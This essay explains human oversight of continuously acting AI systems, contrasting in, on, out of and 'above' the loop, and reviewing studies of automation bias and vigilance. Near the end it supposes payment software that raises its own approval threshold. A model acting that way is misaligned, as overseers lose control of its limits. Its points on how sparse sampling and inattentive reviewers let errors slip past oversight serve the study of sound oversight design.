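# Humans above the loop: governing AI systems that act continuously within set limits

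## The control loop and the places a person can take

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses part of the world, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again to check the result. Thermostats, autopilots and chemical plants run control loops, and so, increasingly, do systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI systems repeat the cycle so fast or so often that no person could approve each step. The people in charge instead choose what the system should pursue and what it must not do, review the results, and take responsibility for them. "Humans above the loop" is a name for this arrangement. It is adapted from three older phrases (human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop), which engineers, military planners and campaigners have sometimes used to mean different things.

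### How a loop works

On a January evening, a householder sets her living room thermostat to 20 °C. The thermostat reads 19.4 °C, compares that with 20, and switches the boiler on. When the reading rises past 20.5 °C, the thermostat switches the boiler off. The room then cools, and the boiler comes on again just below 19.5 °C. This cycle may repeat a dozen times by midnight without the householder deciding anything beyond the target temperature.

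Engineers write the comparison as a subtraction. If r is the temperature the householder asked for and y is the temperature the sensor reads, the error is e = r − y. The thermostat turns the boiler on when e rises above 0.5, turns it off when e falls below −0.5, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The half-degree margin stops the boiler from switching on and off whenever the reading fluctuates around 20 degrees. The manufacturer chose that margin, and the householder has probably never heard of it.

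Either a person or a machine can run a control loop. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) gives the example of an industrial oven. A technician reads the thermometer, keeps a target and a tolerance in mind, and turns dials or opens vents until the oven's temperature matches the target. An automatic controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a setpoint and drives heaters or fans, with extra routines that filter out noise, anticipate trends and prevent overshoot. Schrills and Franke present their wider model as a framework that still needs testing, but the loop at its centre is standard control theory. Because the loop has the same structure whoever runs it, somebody has to decide separately which parts of the work a person should keep.

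Cycle time is how long the control loop takes to run once. A thermostat can safely take a minute per cycle because rooms cool slowly, but a controller that keeps a small drone level has to complete many cycles a second.

The objective is what people tell the system to pursue, in this case a room at 20 °C. A limit restricts what the system may do or the conditions it may bring about. A boiler with a safety cut-out shuts off when its water gets too hot, however cold the room is. The system works towards its objective all evening and ideally never reaches the limit.

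An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools such as a web browser or a payments system. It is usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Some technical writers use "agent" differently. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, apply it to a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward.

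Language-model agents tend to run smaller loops inside a larger one. Schrills and Franke describe a writing assistant that searches online and has to determine when it has searched enough. It may also generate sample sentences for the user to choose a tone from, and run a spelling check when its confidence in a word is low. A user who picks among the samples takes part in one of these loops and may know nothing about the others. Saying that there is a human in the loop therefore gives little assurance unless the loop is specified.

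### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a company uses software to pay its suppliers, and an invoice for £4,200 arrives.

- With a person in the loop, the software matches the invoice to an order and prepares the payment, and the money stays in the account until a clerk approves it. In general, a person is in the loop when each action, or each action of a stated kind, needs that person's approval before it takes effect.
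- With a person on the loop, the software pays. The clerk watches the payments go out on a screen and can stop one, or stop the software altogether. In general, a person is on the loop who watches the system run and can halt or override an action.
- With people out of the loop, the software pays, and nobody approves the payment, watches it or reviews it afterwards.

If the clerk is in the loop, invoices pile up unpaid while she is at lunch. If she is on the loop, payments continue without her, including the wrong ones. Her silence counts as refusal in the first arrangement and approval in the second, and this difference matters more than how many people the company employs to watch screens.

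Hobbs and Li, writing from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attach conditions to each position. For a person to be in the loop, both the person and the machine must know the state of the system, actions must come slowly enough for that to stay true, and the person must have time to evaluate a recommendation before approving it. A clerk who has two seconds per invoice does not meet these conditions, even if the software waits for her click. Hobbs and Li think having a person in the loop suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They put a person on the loop where human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval. They think leaving people out may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible. These pairings are better read as engineering judgement than as findings, because Hobbs and Li say researchers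 still have to work out how safety, trust and ethics differ between levels of human involvement.

A person's position depends more on the kind of action than on the system or the person's job title. If the company requires the clerk's approval for payments above £10,000 and lets the software send smaller ones while she watches, she is in the loop for the larger payments and on it for the smaller ones. Industrial plants combined these positions decades ago. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes nuclear power plants in which electronics triggered the main safeguards, including the injection of high-pressure coolant, when conditions became extreme. The operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely themselves.

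### Where the words came from

By 1967 engineers had a name for the work of a person who oversees a machine that makes small decisions by itself: supervisory control. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Sheridan (1967) and a co-author considered how to work a mechanical hand on the moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to make the round trip, so an operator who steers the hand directly sees each mistake too late to correct it. They proposed a remote unit with a computer that makes limited decisions on the spot while a person supervises from Earth. *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967), a conference paper from the same year, used the term in its title. Eleven years later, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) extended the idea to undersea work in a review of how people control remote submersibles and their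 mechanical arms.

Sheridan chaired a workshop of nine researchers in Florida in 1983 that produced the fullest early definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, as Sheridan and Hennessy reported it, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world). The computer needs only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor to respond to new information. They took the word "supervisor" from offices, where a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary.

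They also broke the supervisor's own work into five steps. She plans, which includes setting subgoals; instructs the computer; monitors it and makes small adjustments; intervenes when necessary; and learns from what happened so that she can plan better. These steps also form loops that run at different speeds, so the supervisor, like the machine, has cycle times of her own. Monitoring and adjusting feed back into each other at very short intervals, an intervention leads to new instructions at intermediate ones, and what she learns reaches the next plan only after a long delay.

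The move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" appears in the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). The plan forecast that by 2047 technology could cut the time needed for the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to microseconds or nanoseconds, and that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. For the near term, the Air Force planned to automate basic missions with a "man in the loop". Under the plan, machines could be permitted to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the plan.

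The forecast leaves one difficulty unresolved. It calls for people to keep the ability to override the system, or change its level of autonomy, "instantaneously during the mission". But nobody can override a single turn of a loop when that turn lasts a microsecond. A person can only stop the turns that come after it.

Three years later, *Losing Humanity* (2012) used the three phrases together to classify robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch published the report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch wrote that people "often" divide such weapons this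 way, and did not claim to have invented the split.

It also counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought oversight would be ineffective if the operator merely rubber-stamped each engagement. The agreement between an advocate and an opponent of these weapons is some reason to take the concern seriously. The labels describe what a person is in a position to do, and that person may still do very little. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) uses a different test, describing autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. A weapon could meet that test even with someone watching it.

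Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a person's state while supervising. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class human supervision and monitoring of automated systems as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. The clerk who watches payments go by is on the loop in Human Rights Watch's vocabulary and out of it in Kaber and Endsley's. Both usages are valid, because Human Rights Watch classified weapons by the powers a person holds over them, while Kaber and Endsley were concerned with how well the person performs once the machine does the work.

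The other use comes from machine learning, where "human in the loop" commonly means that people help to train a model. In supervised learning, as Hobbs and Li explain it, developers train a model on examples labelled with the correct answer, and very often people have added those labels by hand. The loop is the cycle of labelling, training, checking the errors and labelling more, and it can end before the system first acts. Suppose the company's staff mark 50,000 old payments as honest or fraudulent, and a model trained on those labels then blocks suspicious payments without human review. A machine-learning engineer could truthfully call that a human-in-the-loop system, even though no person decides whether to block a payment.

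None of the three phrases fits the householder well. She does not approve the boiler's switching on or off, so she is not in the loop. She is asleep or at work for most of the day and does not monitor the boiler, so she is not on the loop. "Out of the loop" fits badly because she chose the temperature and will change it if the room is cold or the gas bill is high. Hobbs and Li allow for "some initial guidance" from a person in their out-of-the-loop category, while Human Rights Watch reserved the phrase for machines that act without any human input, so the sources disagree on whether she belongs there.

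Accounts of automated systems have long included people who choose the rules but decide none of the actions. The Air Force's planners wanted commanders to set how much autonomy a system has for each type of mission, just as they set rules of engagement for their troops. Sheridan and Hennessy list five steps: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the results. "On the loop" covers monitoring and intervening, but "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" all leave out the other three steps, so the people who choose the rules still need a name.

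## What "above the loop" means

People are above the loop when they set a system's objective and limits, review its results and answer for them, and leave the individual actions to the system. At the company that pays its suppliers by software, the finance director is above the loop. She lets the software pay any invoice that matches an order, but payments above £10,000 and invoices with new bank details go to the clerk. On the first Monday of each month she reads a report of what the software paid, and she changes the rules if she dislikes the results.

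### Four tests

Four questions tell the director's position apart from the clerk's:

- What do people decide? The director decides rules. The clerk decides whether a particular £12,000 leaves the account.
- When do they decide it? The director decides between one review and the next, the clerk each time an invoice reaches her.
- What power do they keep? The director can revise the rules, suspend the software or withdraw it for good.
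- Who answers for the results? If the software pays a fraudster, the director has to explain to the board why her rules let the payment through.

Deciding by rules is harder than the payments example suggests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the leader of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Before it starts, she writes down its purposes, the tools and data it may use, and the conditions under which it must hand a case back to her. She also lists "considerations", the values the agent should weigh when no rule settles the matter. Suppose she cares about mentoring but didn't think to write it down, and the agent keeps declining meetings with students because they ask at short notice and collaborators book early. Each refusal is reasonable, but by Friday the students have had no supervision.

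Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody can list such commitments completely in advance. They ask the leader to write down what she can, inspect the pattern of the agent's actions, and revise. They doubt that anyone can meet this standard with the agents now in use, and they would rather wait before using agents for high-risk purposes.

Governing a system, unlike merely designing it, requires the power to revise its constraints. Every design choice constrains what a machine does later, so Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, set conditions that keep designers from counting as overseers. People must set the constraints while the system is in service, for a particular setting, and must be able to inspect the results and change the constraints afterwards. By this standard, the householder's 20 °C setting is a decision from above the loop. The half-degree margin that the manufacturer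 fixed inside her thermostat is a design choice, because nobody can revise it during the thermostat's life.

The timing of a decision affects what the person making it can know. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who sets a goal, one who confirms a transaction and one who investigates an incident see different information, with different delays and workloads. For example, a director can see that payments to one supplier have tripled since March, while a clerk can see that the supplier's name is misspelt on an invoice. Neither view replaces the other, and a company that moves everyone to monthly reports will miss the misspelt names.

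In *Who Is Actually in the Loop?*, McDonough distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. Responsibility is doing the work, and people can delegate it, even to software. Accountability is being answerable for the outcome. Liability is bearing the legal or financial consequences, some of which a company can pass to an insurer or a supplier by contract. The payment software does the work, and the director stays accountable for it. Somebody should also be accountable when a clerk approves every payment, so naming an accountable person does not by itself show that anyone is above the loop.

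### The definitions in symbols

A little notation makes the differences between the positions easier to see. It only restates the definitions in shorter form, and no published formula lies behind it. In cycle t, the system senses a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ by a policy π, a rule that turns what it senses into what it does:

aₜ = π(sₜ; θ), with θ = (J, L, E)

The settings θ consist of the objective J, the limits L and the escalation rule E, which lists the states in which the system must hand the case to a person.

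- In the loop: aₜ takes effect only if a person says yes to it.
- On the loop: aₜ takes effect unless a person vetoes it within a time window w.
- Above the loop: aₜ takes effect without a yes and without a veto window. People can change only θ, at reviews a time R apart, where R is much longer than the cycle time τ.
- Out of the loop: aₜ takes effect, and nobody revisits θ.

If a thermostat runs one cycle a minute and the householder reconsiders the temperature once a week, R is 10,080 times τ. If the company's software handles 400 invoices every working day, it handles about 8,000 between the director's monthly reviews. No particular ratio marks the boundary, but R has to be long compared with τ because someone who changed the settings in every cycle would in effect be choosing the actions.

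Baum and Laux call a person whose approval is required a "gate" and a person who can veto a "switch". They argue that an influential scale of automation levels obscures this difference by placing the two on adjacent steps, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority. If the veto window w is shorter than the time a person needs to notice, decide and press a button, she cannot use her veto in time.

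Baum and Laux illustrate this with a car. The driver is in the loop for lane changes because she must confirm each one. She is on the loop for routing because the car picks its own route around traffic unless she overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity, perhaps within a range fixed by law. This puts her above the loop for braking, though Baum and Laux use another term.

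The escalation rule E returns some decisions to people. When an invoice arrives with new bank details, the software stops and the clerk decides, so she is in the loop for that invoice. People can therefore be above the loop for most actions and in it for a few, which the director chooses.

In this notation, "above the loop" differs from "out of the loop" only in whether anyone revisits θ. Hobbs and Li's out-of-the-loop category allows some initial guidance from a person, so it groups a machine that nobody ever checks again with one whose owner reads a report every month, although the two cases are very different.

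### Rival names

Writers on AI oversight use many different prepositions to describe where humans stand in relation to the loop. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that academia, government and industry use these terms inconsistently, and "above the loop" is a good example.

Baum and Laux would say the finance director is on the loop. They count a person as on the loop if the system produces its output without her but she could change the output or the process. They distinguish synchronous oversight (watching live), asynchronous oversight (reviewing logs afterwards) and anticipatory oversight (setting constraints beforehand). This definition rightly groups together everyone who can correct a process without being needed for it to run. However, it uses the same term for a clerk who can stop a payment and a director who learns of it three weeks later. Baum and Laux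 acknowledge that only synchronous oversight can change a decision before it takes effect, and for fast systems that difference seems enough to justify a separate term.

Red Hat, a software company, lists ten patterns of human involvement. People above the loop set policies, goals and boundaries but take no part in operations. People over the loop do the same but can also veto the system's actions. Reviewing results is a separate pattern, "behind the loop". Red Hat's "above" is therefore looser than the four tests, because it would include executives who publish AI guidelines and never look at what the system did.

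Other writers use "over the loop" differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses it for an architecture rather than a person. Institutions operate this "governance control plane", which decides, enforces and records over the loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) summarises Singh and Szajnfarber's version as a position of power over the system's goals and constraints. A hospital that buys software with "human over-the-loop oversight" cannot tell from the phrase whether anyone can stop a single action. Red Hat's veto would put a person on the loop for any action she can catch in time. The finance director has a different power, to suspend the whole system, which does not affect a payment that has already been sent.

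"Human-in-command" has the most official pedigree. According to *Let Me Take Over*, the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI offered it in its ethics guidelines, alongside "in the loop" and "on the loop", as a way to achieve human oversight. The guidelines date from 2019, and later writers have read the term in ways that are hard to reconcile:

- In *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, people in command oversee the system's overall operation, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. The example is a regulator that sets ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare.
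- In *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, they oversee its overall activity and decide when and how to intervene in any particular situation.
- Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give them ultimate authority over the system's objectives. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial.
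- Red Hat means strict control of a subordinate tool, as when a surgeon directs a robot.

The regulator may be above the loop, while the researcher and the surgeon are in it. A person who decides whether to intervene in a particular situation is on the loop. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* also counts someone who can intervene during the design cycle as on the loop, so the finance director might be on the loop while she drafts her rules and in command once they are running. The term "in command" is still useful because it includes the choice of whether to use the system at all. A director who can adjust the payment software but has no authority to get rid of it lacks part of the power that the four tests require.

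McDonough's "human accountable for the loop" comes closest in practice. He asks who owns each system, and expects organisations to keep a register of their AI agents that lists each one's owner, scope of authority, risk level and review date. But an organisation can name a manager as owner without giving her any say over the limits, and she would then answer for rules that other people chose.

*ProofAgent Harness* (2026) uses a newer, narrower term, "human on the bridge", for experts who prepare the material for testing AI agents before release, so that nobody has to review every transcript. They also work in advance, but they shape the test and don't set the limits of the running system.

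Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) contends that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to distance people further from the systems. The objection applies to all of this vocabulary, and "above" moves people further away still while suggesting they have more authority. This is a fair warning about how organisations might use the phrase. The four tests partly answer it, because an outsider can check them by asking to see the rules, the review dates, the most recent change and the name of the person accountable.

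### Two meanings of "AI in the loop"

Reversing the phrase to "AI in the loop" has caused further confusion. Hornby (2026), writing for the consultancy AlixPartners, offers a view on governance in *Hornet 7*. Hornby thinks that people can no longer realistically stay in the loop where it matters most, and proposes that other machines replace them there while people move above the loop. Here, "AI in the loop" means that the AI acts or checks inside the cycle.

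Researchers had already given the phrase nearly the opposite meaning. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes an AI-in-the-loop system as one where people make the final decisions and the AI assists them. The company's software would be AI in the loop in this sense if it only flagged invoices that looked suspicious and staff decided whether to pay each one. Red Hat uses the phrase this way too.

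The mix-up matters in practice because the two kinds of AI go wrong in different ways. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) associates the assisting kind with people misreading the AI's output or relying on it too heavily, and the acting kind with the AI taking wrong actions. Training staff helps with misreading, but it does little about a payment the AI made without any of them seeing it.

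### Rule-setting as computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts arrangements by how the machine consults a person. It borrows the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what machines can in principle compute. An oracle machine runs a program that at certain points writes a question on a tape, gets an answer from an outside source (the oracle) and carries on. In the paper's version, the oracle is a person. A question is a "real query" if different answers can lead to different outputs. The person can also answer with a stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output, but this option alone does not make a query real.

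This gives them three classes, which they illustrate with a program that plans a car journey:

- Trivial monitoring. The machine asks no real queries, and the person can only stop it. The program offers one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- Endpoint action. The machine asks exactly one real query, and the answer is its output. The program offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and some others, and the driver picks.
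- Involved interaction. The machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no maximum set beforehand. The driver says she wants to visit her brother, the program asks when and with whom, and it may end up suggesting the train.

A machine under trivial monitoring computes a total function by itself, so it gives an output for every input, whatever the person would have said. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns its whole problem into a single question for the person and passes on the answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can ask many questions and base later ones on earlier answers.

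The scheme sometimes conflicts with Baum and Laux's because Chiodo and colleagues look at whether a person can change what happens, while Baum and Laux look at whether anything happens without her. For example, a clerk might be able to approve or refuse a payment but not alter it. Baum and Laux count her as in the loop, because no money moves without her approval. Chiodo and colleagues count her as only a trivial monitor, because she cannot change what the machine computes. They equate trivial monitoring with being on the loop and having only the power to stop the system.

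Setting rules in advance has no class of its own in the scheme. Chiodo and colleagues mention human-in-command, where people determine the high-level functioning of the AI, but do not formalise it. Whether it fits an existing class depends on what counts as one computation. If every payment is a separate computation, the director's rules are already in place when it starts, and the machine sends her no queries. The arrangement then falls among the out-of-the-loop systems that Chiodo and colleagues set aside, or under trivial monitoring if she has a stop switch. If a whole year of payments is one computation, each monthly review counts as a real query, because new rules change the payments that follow. The arrangement is then an involved interaction, provided the number of reviews is not fixed. The formalism permits this reading because Chiodo and colleagues count interventions that the machine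 did not request.

So the same director can fall at either end of the scale. The paper suggests that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly because the person can catch problems before the final output. A monthly review comes too late to do this for payments already made. The classes describe whether a person's answers can matter and how often the machine asks for them, but not how late the answers arrive. A description of a system that acts on the world throughout its run therefore needs to state the delay separately.

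Chiodo and colleagues also note that answering twenty yes-or-no questions in sequence is computationally equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, a little over a million. This bears on writing rules because a director who sets twenty switches in advance makes such a choice before seeing any of the cases, and no person could work through the whole list.

### Hard cases

Suppose only the board reviews the payment software, once a year, and the software handles about 100,000 invoices between reviews. A yearly review may be enough if the software can only pay known suppliers the amounts on their orders, and if somebody can reconvene the board early. Baum and colleagues expect frequent, small reviews to supply material for rarer, broader ones. In most companies the director would be above the loop and the board above the director.

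A bigger doubt is whether the board decides anything. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) uses the name "Minotaur" for arrangements in which AI drives the logic of the work while people supervise, handle exceptions or carry formal accountability. One of its examples is an executive committee that relies on an AI system for the logic of capital allocation and steps in mainly in exceptional cases. Leaders in this position may believe their oversight is still strong. A board that signs forty pages of settings drafted by the vendor, or by the AI itself, has approved the rules without really choosing them. It would be above the loop only formally, but its minutes would look the same as those of a board that had chosen its own rules.

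A person may be able to stop a system but not be watching it. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian. The operator's job was to watch and take over if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues, citing the US accident investigation, report that the operator had been looking down since six seconds before the impact and that the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before it. Under Baum and Laux's causal definition, the operator may still be on the loop, because she could intervene. Their stricter definition of a human overseer requires someone who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially.

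The operator, who had looked away, was not above the loop either, having chosen none of the car's rules. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the legal consequences nevertheless fell on the operator and not on Uber, so the person held responsible had not set the limits. The finance director can have a stop button and never watch a payment go out, and she is still above the loop if she reads her monthly report and acts on it. If she stops reading the report, nobody revisits the rules, and the software is out of the loop even if the organisation chart shows her in charge.

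The role of a reviewer who checks 1% of actions depends on when she checks them and what she can change. If the software holds back one payment in a hundred until she approves it, she is in the loop for those payments and has no role in the rest. If she reads the sample afterwards and can change the rules, she is above the loop. If she reads it afterwards and can only report errors, she supplies evidence to whoever is above the loop. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) have a role similar to this last one. They review records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers.

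The sample also limits what she can find. If the software makes 8,000 payments a month and one in a thousand is wrong, a random 1% sample has roughly an 8% chance of containing any of the eight bad payments (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077). She is much more likely to catch a fault that affects a fifth of all payments. But even at that rate, she would probably miss the research leader's neglected students, because each refusal looks fine when she reads it alone. She would need a different kind of review that counts refusals by type of correspondent.

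The last case is a system that may rewrite its own limits. Chiodo and colleagues list problematic self-adaptation of the AI as one way human-in-the-loop arrangements fail. It is at least as serious for people above the loop, because they control only the settings. If the software can raise its own £10,000 threshold whenever invoices pile up, the director no longer decides the limit, even if she still reads the monthly report and answers to the board.

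Some self-adjustment is harmless. A thermostat can learn when the householder gets up and adjust the temperature between 17 °C and 21 °C, while the householder still sets that range. Similarly, the payment software could propose a higher threshold and wait for the director to agree. She would then be in the loop for changes to the rules while staying above it for payments. She needs at least one limit that the software cannot change, and the software must also be unable to change the rule about which limits it may change.

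## The case for moving people out of individual decisions

When a company moves its finance director above the loop, nobody looks at most payments before the money leaves. The argument for accepting this has four premises:

1. The system acts faster, or more often, than people can judge its actions.
2. People who have to approve actions at that pace end up approving them without judging them.
3. Watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong also fails, because attention and skill decline as the system improves.
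4. Human judgement therefore does more good when people spend it on rules.

The last premise needs support of its own, since people who review badly might also write bad rules.

### Speed and volume

Some systems act too fast for anyone to judge individual actions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of trading algorithms that exploit price differences within millionths of a second. Hiring more staff would not help, because no person can think that quickly.

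In other systems, the only obstacle to human review is the number of decisions. Crootof and colleagues note that by February 2020 users were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Anyone can judge one of those videos, but watching them all at normal speed would take 30,000 people at any given moment, or 90,000 working in eight-hour shifts.

Suppose a large payments firm runs software that takes 50,000 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 417 hours, a full day's work for 52 people who never pause. At the company with 400 invoices a day, one clerk could check them all in three hours and twenty minutes, so the company can't use volume as its reason to stop approving each one.

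Even 52 reviewers might be worth paying for. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a short financial brief to work out when checking everything saves time. Checking the whole brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes ten hours to put right, so full checking saves time once the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. If a wrong payment also takes ten hours to put right, a 30-second check saves time once more than about one payment in 1,200 is wrong. But this assumes that the reviewer always catches the error.

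Software can save labour by flagging suspicious actions so that people review only those. If it flags 1% of the 50,000, the review takes about four hours. Whether 1% is enough depends on how well the software identifies errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. At those rates, the payments firm would need 15 to 20 full-time reviewers. The firm's tasks are different, so the percentages may not apply, but they are a reason not to assume that 1% is enough.

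Errors can also be missed at both the flagging and the correcting stage. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-assistance payments. In its main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. A firm that reviews only flagged cases can't find the errors its software is unable to detect. In the simulation, raising the flagging rate to 100% let 21 jurisdictions meet their error target through flags alone, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought the number to 27.

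### Approval without judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the product. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

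| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The product was simulated and had a 30% error rate after the first ten cases, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists err in a hospital.

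Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment on reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

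The evidence is thinner for the premise that the pace of work is to blame. Dratsch's radiologists deferred to bad advice over only 50 images. Difficulty seems to matter, since people defer more as an output becomes harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. But an older observation suggests that a heavier workload can reduce deference. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) quotes a 1972 report that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

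Reports from outside the laboratory suggest that both haste and lack of skill can make a review meaningless. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, recounts press reports that Israeli operators, under pressure to strike quickly, approved target lists from an AI system called Lavender that they had no time to verify. It also describes Microsoft's "digital escorts", American staff who entered code changes on government systems for engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes, so more time would not have helped much. People who check the work of AI agents can also be confident and wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that its 36 participants often missed defects that produced no visible failure.

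There is some evidence against the premise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that tested whether doctors adopted a chatbot's text. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

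People can also err by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who had access to it got very little of its advantage.

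Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the hope that pairing a person with a machine will combine the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which date back to 1951. Lawmakers see that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, so they put a person in the loop. This may produce the worst of both, because the person slows the machine down but it still runs too fast for the person to consider the unusual case.

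Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An instrument showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff took actions that uncovered the core. This looks like human error, but the plant had not given the staff what they needed to deal with emergencies, which was the job they were there to do.

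Their remedy is to decide what the person is for and then regulate the person and machine as one system. They take no side on whether a human or an algorithm should make a given decision, so their warning isn't a case for moving people above the loop. The warning also applies to people placed above the loop. For example, if a company's software misreads invoices, appointing a director to write its rules doesn't fix the fault.

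### Watching instead of approving

A company could let the software act and ask the clerk to watch, which puts her on the loop. Bainbridge, writing about chemical plants and flight decks, explained why watching is harder than it sounds. Designers there had automated the routine work and left operators to notice trouble and take over.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. This problem gets worse as systems improve, because errors become rarer. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action sees 960 in an eight-hour day. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer sees about one error a day. If the firm improves its software until one in 100,000 is wrong, the reviewer sees an error only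 about once every 104 working days and must still be paying attention when it appears.

An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants also made operators keep written logs to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

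Taking over is difficult even for someone who notices a problem. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has been watching a screen lacks that feel, so she makes her first decisions with very little information. Her skill has also faded. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects, and may make the process oscillate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

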